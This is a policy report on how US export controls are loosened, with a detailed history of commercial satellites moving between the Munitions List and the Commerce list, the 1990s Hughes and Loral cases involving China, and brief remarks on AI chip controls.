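# Rollbacks of US technology export controls: satellites, encryption, the 2009–2016 list reforms, and what they imply for AI

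## How US export control lists work, and the ways a control can be loosened

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, and to whom. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment, and the Export Control Act of 1949 extended it into peacetime. The US government has since loosened several controls that it had imposed on security grounds, including those on encryption and fast computers around the turn of the century, on commercial satellites and many military parts in the 2010s, and recently on AI chips. In this report, "rollback" means any official act that loosens such a control, from repealing a law to announcing that officials will not enforce a rule.

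How hard it is to roll back a control depends mostly on which of two lists the item is on and whether Congress or an agency put it there.

### Two lists, two departments

The United States Munitions List (USML) is the State Department's list of defense articles: weapons, military vehicles and aircraft, and their parts and technical data. Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, authorizes the President to decide what counts as a defense article, and Presidents have delegated that authority to the Secretary of State. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the accompanying rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules are strict because they control an article based on what it is, regardless of the buyer. Nearly every item on the list needs a license for export to nearly every country, with limited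 exemptions for close allies such as Canada.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List (CCL) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The list covers "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications, and since 2013 it has also included less sensitive military items, in entries known as the 600 series. Under these rules, whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. For example, a machine tool may need a license for one country but not for another.

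The Commerce rules cover almost everything American companies sell abroad but block very little of it. In 2019 only 0.4 percent of US exports by value needed a Commerce license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and BIS denied just over 1 percent of the applications it reviewed for physical goods. The denial rate somewhat understates how much the rules block, since exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

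For decades the Commerce list had a weaker legal basis than the Munitions List. Its statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Each time, the President declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, the dual-use system relied on emergency powers from 1994 until 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act gave it a statute with no expiry date.

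That act left the existing regulations in force until the executive branch chose to change them, so Commerce still has wide freedom to rewrite its own list. But Congress did set some minimum requirements. For example, Commerce must require a license to export technologies that the government identifies as "emerging and foundational" to at least the countries under a US embargo. This includes China because it is under an arms embargo.

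The Defense Department runs neither list but takes part in decisions about both. The regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, requires State to get Defense's concurrence before designating munitions items. An exporter unsure which list covers a product can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, and State must consult Defense and Commerce before it answers. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Technology Security Administration, reviews license applications that State and Commerce refer to it and coordinates Defense's position on proposed changes to either set of regulations.

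### One application under each system

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a radio component to a customer in Mexico. If the component is on the Munitions List, the firm must already have registered with the Directorate and paid a yearly fee, which manufacturers of defense articles owe even if they never export. It then files Form DSP-5 electronically. In the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules, *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* lists the required attachments: a purchase order or contract, a certification by a company official authorized to sign and, for a sale of $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces, a statement about political contributions, fees and commissions.

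State may send the application to Defense, to its own regional bureaus and sometimes to the Energy Department. The Directorate and BIS do not send each other their applications. This separation has led to inconsistent decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* notes cases in which one agency approved and another denied licenses that the same exporter had sought for the same destination.

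A 2008 presidential directive gives State 60 days to decide, with exceptions that include large sales requiring notice to Congress. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* lets State refuse an application whenever it thinks refusal serves world peace, national security or foreign policy, "or is otherwise advisable". The firm can ask for reconsideration within 30 days, but the regulations exclude these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A license covers only the destination, user and use named in it, so the Mexican customer would need the Directorate's written approval before reselling the component.

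If the same component is on the Commerce list instead, the sale may need no license, either because the entry does not restrict exports to Mexico or because a license exception applies. If it does need one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* sets deadlines in calendar days. Within 9 days of registering the application, BIS must decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, with reasons. A department that does not respond in that time counts as having no objection.

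If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, hears the other departments and decides alone. A dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which meets at the assistant secretary level and decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also decides by majority vote, and then to the President. The whole process must end or reach the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on steps such as checking the foreign buyer. Defense can therefore take an objection as far as the President, but it cannot veto an ordinary Commerce license. For a satellite going abroad for launch, however, the applicant needs Defense's approval of a plan for protecting the technology.

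### A US transponder in a French satellite

The two systems differ most sharply in how they treat an American part that a foreign company has built into another product. The law firm Orrick gave the standard example in *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013). A French company builds a satellite with one US-made transponder, which receives a signal and sends it back to the ground. If the transponder is on the Munitions List, the company needs a State Department license to transfer the whole satellite.

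Under the see-through rule, the United States keeps jurisdiction over a controlled part inside a foreign product, however small the part's share of that product. For years the rule was only the State Department's interpretation of its own regulations. Officials called the name a "colloquial phrase" in October 2020 guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a general reorganization of the ITAR's opening part, added the principle to the regulations.

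Commerce instead uses a de minimis rule, under which a foreign product escapes US control if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, last updated in January 2025, lists the limit as 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a small group of embargoed and terrorism-supporting states. Some items have no allowance, including most satellite parts (the 9x515 entries) and most 600 series parts when the finished product is bound for a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

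Put invented prices on the example. The satellite is worth $200 million and the transponder, its only American part, $4 million, or 2 percent.

| Where the transponder is listed | French maker delivers to Mexico | French maker delivers to China |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions List | State must approve | State must approve, and ordinarily refuses |
| Commerce list, satellite entries | Outside US control, since 2% is below 25% | Under Commerce rules, since no share is small enough |
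| Commerce list, ordinary dual-use entry | Outside US control | Outside US control in most cases |

If the maker bought $60 million of controlled American parts, the share would rise to 30 percent and the Mexican delivery would come under Commerce rules too. Even then, whether the sale needed a license would depend on how the regulations treat Mexico for that kind of item.

The division between the two systems has a few deliberate exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules* lists an exception for certain Munitions List parts, which pass to Commerce jurisdiction once a manufacturer has built them into a Commerce-controlled product. These parts still count as controlled content in the de minimis calculation. For everything else, the list determines whether a foreign manufacturer can use an American part without giving the US government a say in who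 buys its product. Industry therefore cares a great deal about moving an item from one list to the other, even if it stays controlled.

### Six routes, from the easiest to the hardest

The least formal way to loosen a control is to stop enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and AI model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and never enforced it. But it removed the text from the regulations only in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Such an announcement needs no vote or waiting period, and Congress could stop it only by legislating. But as long as the text remains in the regulations, a later official can start enforcing it, and a cautious exporter may keep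 obeying it.

A control can also be loosened by keeping the license requirement but making licenses easier to get. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they start with no such presumption. Most foreign companies on Commerce's Entity List, which names parties the government considers a security or foreign policy risk, face a presumption of denial. Commerce can write a milder policy into its regulations, but the other departments can still object to each application, so a policy that Defense dislikes may produce fewer licenses than exporters hope.

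License exceptions go further by removing the need for an individual application. The item stays on the list, but anyone who meets the published conditions may ship it. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters send many sensitive items to low-risk countries if they tell the buyer how the list classifies the goods and get the buyer's written promise to follow the terms. BIS creates exceptions by regulation. The rules for the Munitions List are also stricter here, since two committees of Congress must receive 30 days' notice before the President can exempt a whole country from licensing. That requirement does not apply to Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia.

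Many entries on the Commerce list cover a product only above some level of performance, such as a computer's speed. When BIS raises that threshold, products below the new level immediately drop out of the entry for every buyer in every country it covered. Raising a threshold is therefore less selective than granting an exception, which can carry conditions. The Defense Department comments on the proposed change but cannot object later, because there are no license applications left to review.

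Commerce can take any of these steps without asking Congress, unless a statute requires it to, and it can act quickly. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic needed only the department's permission to bring back two models under export control (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

Moving an item from the Munitions List to the Commerce list is slower because State has to remove it, with Defense's agreement, Commerce has to write an entry for it, and the President has to notify Congress. Under section 38(f)(1) of the Arms Export Control Act, the President may not remove an item from the Munitions List until 30 days after notifying the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate. The notice must describe the controls that will apply to the item afterwards. Section 38(f) doesn't give the committees a vote, so to stop a transfer Congress would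 have to pass a law, which the President could veto. Defense has more power to stop a transfer, since it can withhold its agreement.

Congress loses some oversight of sales when items move from State's control list to Commerce's. The Congressional Record (2019) prints a section 38(f)(1) notice that State sent to the Senate in November of that year, and in January 2020 State and Commerce published the rules that moved many firearms to the Commerce list. The change ended congressional review of individual sales of semiautomatic guns. Commerce restored notice of some of those sales in 2022, as Abramson (2022) described in *Congress Notifications Reinstated on Some Gun Exports*, but it did so through its own regulation, which it could withdraw. Congress has better protection for the heaviest equipment in the 600 series because section 38(f)(6) keeps the old reporting duties in force after the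 move.

A control is hardest to loosen when Congress has written it into law, because State and Commerce then cannot move the item until Congress passes a repeal, even if the President wants them to. A 1998 statute put commercial satellites in this position by placing them under the ITAR. The defense authorization act for 2013 repealed that requirement and restored the President's power to move satellites, but State and Commerce still had to go through the list transfer described above. Congress also attached conditions, including a continued ban on satellite exports to China. Many legislators bargain over a repeal, and any of them with enough leverage can ask for a restriction to stay.

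This order ranks the ways of loosening a control by their legal obstacles, not their effects. A generous license exception may free more trade than the transfer of a whole category, and a later President can revoke the exception as easily as an earlier one created it.

### What other governments have to agree to

Most entries on the Commerce list also reflect commitments to other countries, made through four multilateral groups. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, approved in 1996, whose 42 members agree to control a common list of munitions and another of dual-use goods. Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee of Western allies, in which one member could block another's exports. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself whether to grant a license, and nobody can enforce the common lists against it.

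Washington can soften its review policy, create exceptions or approve more licenses without asking anyone abroad. Removing an item from the common lists, however, requires the consensus of all participants, and those lists usually change only once a year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in good conditions. Russia is one of the participants, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* judges consensus on anything geopolitically significant to be unattainable. That analysis concerns new controls, but deletions require the same consensus. If the United States dropped an item that the others still listed, it would break its own commitment but face no formal penalty.

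Controls that the US adopted outside the common lists, such as those on advanced AI chips since 2022, carry no such commitment, so it can drop them on its own. But they are weaker if sellers in other countries are free to offer the same product, a problem known as foreign availability. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to take this into account. Under the current test, the foreign product must be comparable in quality and actually available in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. An exporter who can show this may get a license denial reversed.

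## How satellites were locked onto the munitions list, and what it cost

The United States controlled most commercial communications satellites as munitions from 1976. It moved them to the Commerce list in two steps in the 1990s, then returned them to the Munitions List in March 1999. Congress ordered the return over President Clinton's objections, after American companies helped China work out why its rockets were exploding. The satellites stayed on the Munitions List for more than fifteen years, while American manufacturers complained that this was driving foreign customers to European suppliers.

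### Two moves to the Commerce list

In September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would allow China to launch American-built satellites. Launching there meant shipping the satellite to a Chinese military base, which counted as an export even if the satellite's owner was Australian. China's Long March rockets shared their boosters with its intercontinental missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable could also improve the missiles. To limit this risk, the two governments signed a technology-protection agreement that December.

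After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended exports of munitions to China, and of satellites to be launched there, but let the President waive the suspension case by case in the national interest. The Congressional Research Service's chronology *China*, last updated in October 2003, lists 13 waivers between 1989 and 1998, covering 20 satellite projects. A launch in China required a waiver no matter which department licensed the satellite.

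On October 23, 1992, the State Department moved communications satellites to Commerce unless they had features in any of nine militarily sensitive categories. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 to keep the rest under State's control, but President Clinton overruled him in March 1996, and the two departments issued the regulations transferring them that October and November. Under the new rules, Commerce licensed the whole satellite even if it contained parts that were on the Munitions List, so the see-through rule did not apply to it.

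### What Hughes and Loral told China

Between 1992 and 1996, three Long March rockets exploded with American-built satellites on board. Hughes built the first two satellites, Optus-B2 and Apstar-2, and Loral built the third, Intelsat 708. The third rocket crashed into a village in February 1996, and China reported six deaths, probably an undercount. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the launch company had found and fixed the faults, which drew the satellite makers into the investigations.

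After the January 1995 explosion, Hughes engineers met with Chinese rocket engineers over several months. Defense Department reviewers later concluded that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese calculated air pressure on the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. They also concluded that Hughes had shown the Chinese how to improve their coupled loads analysis, which predicts how a rocket and its payload shake each other in flight. A single Commerce licensing officer cleared the resulting report for release to China without consulting State or Defense. Commerce said its 1994 license already covered all the information in the report. State and Defense considered this kind of help a "defense service", which only State could license.

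The handling of the 1992 failure was also muddled. A US House select committee found that a US official seemed to have approved the technical information Hughes gave China, but that Hughes lacked the proper license.

Loral's case concerned the rocket's guidance system. China traced the 1996 crash to the inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's motion, and asked Loral's Wah Lim to chair a committee to review that finding. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, Lim recruited four engineers from Loral, two from Hughes and one from Germany's Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired specialists from three other organizations. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing in April and May 1996, interviewed more than 100 engineers and technical staff with no US official present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. The Chinese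 participants received a draft report on May 7, six days before Loral gave it to the State and Defense Departments. Loral said that the review had only agreed with China's diagnosis of a defective solder joint, and that no significant technology had been transferred.

The dates do not support the several members of Congress who blamed the looser controls of 1996 for these events. Lim's committee had drafted its report six months before the 1996 transfer took effect, and State kept authority over failure investigations afterwards. The partial transfer of 1992 better explains the Hughes case. The Pentagon monitored only launches that State had licensed, and Apstar-2 had a Commerce license, so no Pentagon monitor attended its launch or the investigation.

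It is still unclear how much the American advice improved China's missiles. Pentagon analysts concluded in a classified 1997 study that the two companies had significantly improved Chinese missile guidance and harmed national security. In May 1999, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported no evidence that American technology had reached the long-range missiles China had deployed by then, and thought that help from other countries was probably more important. But it also concluded that the information could improve China's present and future missiles. China reported 27 successful space launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. The American advice may have contributed to this, but Chinese engineers also had strong reasons to fix the faults themselves. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

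The companies paid civil penalties, and the Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes in 2002. Loral settled with State for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 after State charged them with 123 violations. Lockheed Martin had settled for $13 million in 2000 over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. Each settlement included money the company would spend on its own compliance.

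### Congress acted before the Cox Report

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The story quickly became a partisan scandal. That February, Clinton had waived the sanctions for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, although Justice had warned that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had also been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

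The House reacted within weeks. On May 20 it added several satellite amendments to the annual defense bill, including a ban on satellite exports to China, which passed by 364 to 54. On June 18 it voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The Senate's version of the defense bill had no satellite restrictions. In September negotiators from the two chambers agreed to return satellite licensing to the State Department but leave out the ban.

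Clinton signed the bill on October 17, 1998, because he thought the act as a whole was good for national defense. But he wrote in his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act* (Clinton, 1998) that he was "strongly opposed" to the satellite transfer, and he urged Congress to stop it before it took effect, which Congress did not do. When the White House reportedly drafted an executive order to give Commerce a continuing role, the chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to warn Clinton against violating the law.

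Congress passed the law's satellite provisions after press reports and more than a dozen hearings in the spring and summer of 1998. Clinton signed the law more than two months before the Cox committee approved its report, which was still classified, on December 30. The committee recommended that the executive branch "aggressively implement" the new law's satellite provisions. Satellites moved to the Munitions List on March 15, 1999, and the committee released the public version of its report, known as the Cox Report, on May 25. Accounts of the episode often reverse this order and treat the law as a response to the report.

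The Cox Report did influence later legislation. Its most alarming passages concerned the theft of nuclear weapon secrets from American laboratories. In June 1999 the House voted 428 to 0 for an amendment by Cox that adopted 21 of the report's 38 recommendations in full or in part. Congress included many of these measures in the next defense act, which tightened the monitoring of satellite launches abroad.

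### What section 1513 covered

Section 1513 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* orders that "all satellites and related items" then on the Commerce list move to the Munitions List. The President can normally decide what belongs on the Munitions List, but the section opens with "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrode that power for satellites and kept them on the list. They became the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to control as weapons.

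The scandal had involved communications satellites, but the law covered all satellites. Section 1516 defined "related items" as satellite fuel, ground support and test equipment, the hardware that joins a satellite to its rocket, replacement parts and certain rocket motors. In March 1999 the State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) applied the control to all spacecraft, including research satellites but not the International Space Station, and to every component specifically designed or modified for them. Companies also needed a State-approved agreement before giving foreigners technical help with a satellite, even if all the information was already public.

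For a while, exporters could not tell which parts had moved. Some Commerce entries also covered "space qualified" components, and in early 2001 the administration was still deciding whether to transfer 16 of them to State.

Section 1514 added conditions for launches abroad. The exporter needed the Defense Department to approve a plan for protecting the technology and the National Security Agency to approve another for encryption. Defense had to monitor every stage of the launch at the exporter's expense, and the exporter had to notify Defense before any meeting with the foreign launch provider. If a launch failed, American companies needed a State license to join the investigation. Launches by NATO members and other major allies were exempt from these conditions, although State reserved the right to impose them. An American satellite sold to a French customer and launched on a French rocket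 could therefore avoid the monitors, but it still needed a munitions license.

The transfer also changed who could block a sale. Under the plan State sent to Congress in January 1999, Commerce could comment on applications, but only Defense could veto them. Large contracts, generally those worth $50 million or more, required notice to Congress.

Supporters of the old arrangement soon tried to restore it. In August 2001 the House International Relations Committee approved a provision returning satellites to Commerce's control if they would not be launched from China. The House Armed Services Committee removed the provision in March 2002, and the full House never voted on the bill.

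### Why the fall in market share is hard to interpret

The most common evidence that the transfer hurt US industry is the American share of the world satellite market. In February 2001 the Satellite Industry Association told Cox and another member of Congress that US makers' share of orders for geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator, had fallen from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. The association counted only American and European makers. It reported 19 American orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, which implies that European orders rose from about 6 to about 16.

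The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), for which Commerce ran the survey, measured the US share by manufacturing revenue instead. That share fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents American manufacturers, gave a much larger drop, from 73 to 27 percent, in *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*.

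The best case against attributing these figures to export controls is Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (CSIS, 2020). Hoffner tracked the revenue share into later years than most studies cover and found that it had begun to recover by 2009. It reached 69 percent in 2013, when satellites were still on the Munitions List.

| What the share measures | Before the transfer | After the transfer | Source |
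|---|---|---|---|
| US and European orders for geostationary satellites | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) | Satellite Industry Association, in Congressional Research Service |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| "Commercial satellites" | 73% | 27% | AIA |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, later year | | 69% (2013) | Hoffner |

These figures differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because they are based on few orders. In 1997 the United States and Europe together took only about 25 orders for geostationary satellites, so a single contract shifted the American share by four percentage points. That year was also a peak for American makers, so any later year looks worse by comparison.

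The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the sale, so the 1996–1998 revenue comes mostly from satellites ordered by about 1995. Hoffner argues that satellites were still munitions when these orders were placed, so the comparison doesn't show how Commerce control affected sales. This is only partly right, since the 1992 rule had already moved many communications satellites to Commerce. But satellites ordered while Commerce controlled all of them, between late 1996 and early 1999, would mostly have produced revenue between 1999 and 2002, and the standard comparison leaves out nearly all of that period.

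The market also shrank. Worldwide commercial launches fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, after the dot-com crash. This could reduce the US share because the customers who disappeared had often bought American satellites. Iridium and Globalstar, which had bought their large low-orbit fleets mainly from Lockheed Martin and Loral, went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned fleet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's own figures fit this explanation. Since 1999 the US share had fallen by 20 percent for all commercial communications satellites but by only 10 percent for geostationary ones. The end of the low-orbit boom probably explains much of that difference.

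The crash cannot explain the drop in American makers' geostationary orders by 2000, however, because the combined American and European total was slightly higher that year than in 1997. European buyers may have preferred European makers. American companies told the laboratory that this was the second biggest barrier to foreign sales, after US export controls. European governments also had their own reasons to build a space industry, including security and jobs. But European preferences and US export controls overlap as causes. Some American companies said that the European Space Agency was funding substitutes for American parts to avoid the ITAR.

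The recovery by 2013 is good evidence that the Munitions List alone did not keep American makers' market share small. But their share might have recovered sooner or risen further without the control, so the recovery doesn't show that the control was harmless. Because so much changed in the same few years, the control's effect can't be isolated using national market shares.

### What companies said they lost

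Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking companies about particular sales. The 2007 study sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 companies and business units in the space industry and received 202 usable replies. Respondents reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the ITAR between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. According to Hoffner, this equaled about 1 percent of US space revenue and 17 percent of foreign sales.

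State denied fewer than 1 percent of the license applications, so refusals caused little of this loss. The companies mainly blamed delay. State took more than three months on average to process a technical assistance agreement, the approval a company needs before discussing technical details with a foreign customer. Compliance also cost the industry an average of $49 million a year. Defenders of the control could cite a 2001 study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that found similar average licensing times at State and Commerce. But those averages could hide a large difference for satellite sales, which often require several approvals in sequence.

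A company may blame the ITAR for a sale it would have lost on price, and the respondents had an interest in looser rules. But a survey also misses customers who never asked for an American bid. The same study found that the industry as a whole was healthy. Its workforce had grown by 22 percent in four years, and exports made up less than 10 percent of its revenue, so military and other domestic customers protected most companies from losses abroad.

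CSIS published its own study in February 2008. It used a survey of more than 200 American companies and concluded that smaller suppliers had suffered most, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). This was apparently the same survey that the Air Force and Commerce had conducted. If so, the study adds little independent evidence on lost sales. The record of a 2009 hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities*, reprints the study's findings in full. One of the study's co-chairs also presented them at another hearing that April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Controls on Satellite Technology* (2009).

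Commerce's "Deep Dive" survey was far larger, with 3,780 replies from companies, universities and other organizations between June 2012 and April 2013. Of those respondents, 995 had exported space products or services under the control system. Hoffner gives the survey's estimate of lost foreign sales as $988 million to $2 billion for 2009–2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. This is less than the 2007 estimate, despite the much wider coverage. Because the two surveys covered different groups, the lower figure is weak evidence that losses had shrunk, but it is no evidence that they were growing.

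The industry's estimates were higher. AIA put the loss at $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 and about 9,000 direct jobs annually, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times what companies reported in the 2007 survey. SpaceNews reported that more than 70 percent of respondents to an AIA survey of satellite and component makers had lost sales. In the much broader Deep Dive, about a quarter of those who answered said they had avoided exporting products controlled under the ITAR.

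The government surveys are the better guide to the size of the loss, which was probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That was small for the industry as a whole but large for the companies that depended on foreign buyers.

### "ITAR-free" satellites and the small suppliers

A European manufacturer could avoid the see-through rule only by using no American parts on the Munitions List. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising such satellites as "ITAR-free", and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued to sell them.

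The main attraction of ITAR-free satellites was access to Chinese rockets, which American rules had closed to satellites with American parts. The first ITAR-free satellite flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes another that the operator Eutelsat had booked on a Long March for 2010. The Chinese bid was as much as 40 percent below those of Western launch companies. Customers whose satellites had American parts could not use that rocket, so the ITAR affected their launch costs as well as the choice of manufacturer.

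These satellites influenced the debate more than the market. Thales had given up its ITAR-free line by 2013, and hardly anyone was selling an ITAR-free satellite when satellites left the Munitions List in 2014. State Department investigators found that the most successful model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled parts. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex in New York, had shipped components for it without the required licenses. European industry evidently found it hard to replace every American part, even with a strong commercial reason to do so.

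Small component makers nevertheless had good reason to worry. A European satellite builder could avoid the ITAR by no longer buying American batteries, sensors or circuits, and the maker of such a part might have few other products to sell. In the Deep Dive, 257 respondents said that US controls had encouraged foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them, and 223 said the controls had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free ones. A customer's switch to non-American parts can also last for years, because once engineers have tested a part for use in space, they have little reason to replace it when the rules change.

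Compliance was also a heavier burden for small companies. A firm with a handful of foreign customers still has to register, classify its products and employ someone who understands the regulations. The 2007 study found that the burden was significantly higher for subcontractors and commodity suppliers than for large prime contractors. The CSIS group added that these companies used foreign sales to help pay for research, so losing exports could eventually weaken suppliers that the Pentagon also relied on. So far, though, the industry's research and development spending had grown by an average of 8 percent a year since 2003, mostly among the smaller companies. The study attributed this growth to their efforts to stay competitive.

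### What happened to China's space industry

China lost its foreign launch business almost immediately. It made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 through 2002, while it continued to launch its own government satellites. Pollpeter (2023), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed the loss to a 1999 act of Congress that prohibited Chinese launches of satellites with American components. But the 1998 law contained no such ban, because the negotiators had removed it. These launches became impossible because the US government stopped issuing the approvals they required.

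The government began blocking satellite exports before jurisdiction over them moved from Commerce to State. In February 1999, the administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system to a consortium with ties to the Chinese military. State returned Loral's application for Chinasat-8 without action in January 2001. That September, State imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for selling missile technology to Pakistan and interpreted them as barring all satellite exports to China.

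The return to the Munitions List probably made these sanctions harder to avoid. When the United States imposed similar sanctions in 1993, Clinton approved an interpretation that allowed exports of two satellites under Commerce's jurisdiction but not of five under State's. After March 1999, no satellites remained under Commerce's jurisdiction, so the same interpretation would have exempted none. Loral and the Hong Kong operator APT had planned to launch their Apstar-5 satellite on a Long March, but booked a different rocket in 2002.

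Foreign suppliers eventually helped China regain some of this business. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted fifteen commercial satellite launches by China between 2002 and late 2008. China also developed its own larger communications satellite, the DFH-4, and Alcatel agreed in 2001 to supply parts for it.

Hwang and Weinstein examined the longer history in a 2022 study for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. They concluded that American export controls had delayed rivals from catching up in satellite technology but had not stopped them. The controls could delay rivals because only a few countries could supply the technology, and they lost much of their effect as more suppliers learned to make it. Hwang and Weinstein judged that such a delay can still be worth having, and that it is easiest to achieve when production is concentrated in a few places. They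 expected the same limits to apply to AI.

It is harder to establish how long the delay lasted, because many other things affected China's progress. Pollpeter emphasized Russian technology and know-how and China's own long-term planning. Both might have mattered less if China could have bought American satellites freely, or all three together might have brought China to the same point earlier.

China has since become a leading space power. *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (Scherer, 2026) found that China led the world in navigation satellite innovation and was narrowing the gap with the United States in the industry as a whole. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) warned that China's advances were making it harder for American space companies to compete abroad. China built this competitive industry even though the United States has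 kept its satellites out of the country throughout this period.

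## How satellites returned to Commerce Department control

The House of Representatives was ready to undo the 1998 satellite law by June 2009, but commercial satellites did not leave the Munitions List until November 2014. In between, the Defense and State Departments assessed the risks, Congress let the President decide again which list satellites belonged on, and officials rewrote the satellite entries on both lists. Congress kept a ban on sending satellites to China.

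### Congress asks for a risk assessment

On June 10, 2009, the House passed H.R. 2410, a foreign relations bill that would have let the President take satellites and their parts off the Munitions List, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce. The bill never became law. Congress instead enacted section 1248 of the defense authorization act for 2010, which required the Secretaries of Defense and State to assess the risks of removing satellites from the list.

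The Departments of Defense and State sent an interim report in May 2011 that named only a few items as no longer critical to national security. The final version, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, followed on April 18, 2012, and went much further. The reviewers came from Defense, State, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies, including the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. They used the method that the administration was applying to the rest of the Munitions List.

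They first asked which items had a military or intelligence purpose and which had almost no buyers except governments. Then they considered who else could supply each item and how much military advantage it gave. An item that gave a critical advantage and was available almost exclusively from the United States was the clearest case for staying on the Munitions List. Last, they described everything that should stay, using measurable limits where they could. Any satellite or part outside those descriptions would move to Commerce.

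This was a large change because the old list treated any part specifically designed or modified for a satellite as a munition, regardless of its function. The departments gave the example of a solar array sized for a communications satellite, which needed nearly the same approvals as a military imaging satellite.

Under the new test, they judged that Commerce could take over communications satellites without classified components, as well as the less capable remote sensing satellites, which photograph or otherwise measure the Earth. For most optical satellites, the proposed dividing line was a telescope opening of 0.35 meters, since a wider opening can produce sharper images. Parts would move with the satellites unless they exceeded separate limits.

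Satellites for purely military or intelligence missions would stay on the Munitions List, as would higher-resolution imaging satellites and spacecraft that could refuel or service others. American help to a foreign launch company would also stay under the ITAR, even if the satellite was on the Commerce list. The departments thought advice from experienced engineers could help a foreign military more than taking apart hardware. The Hughes and Loral cases had involved this kind of advice.

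### What the departments thought the risks were

The departments warned that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites on the transfer list for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. But other countries sold similar satellites under looser rules, so American munitions controls did little to prevent such uses. When foreign builders avoided American parts, the US government also lost a source of information about what other countries were building.

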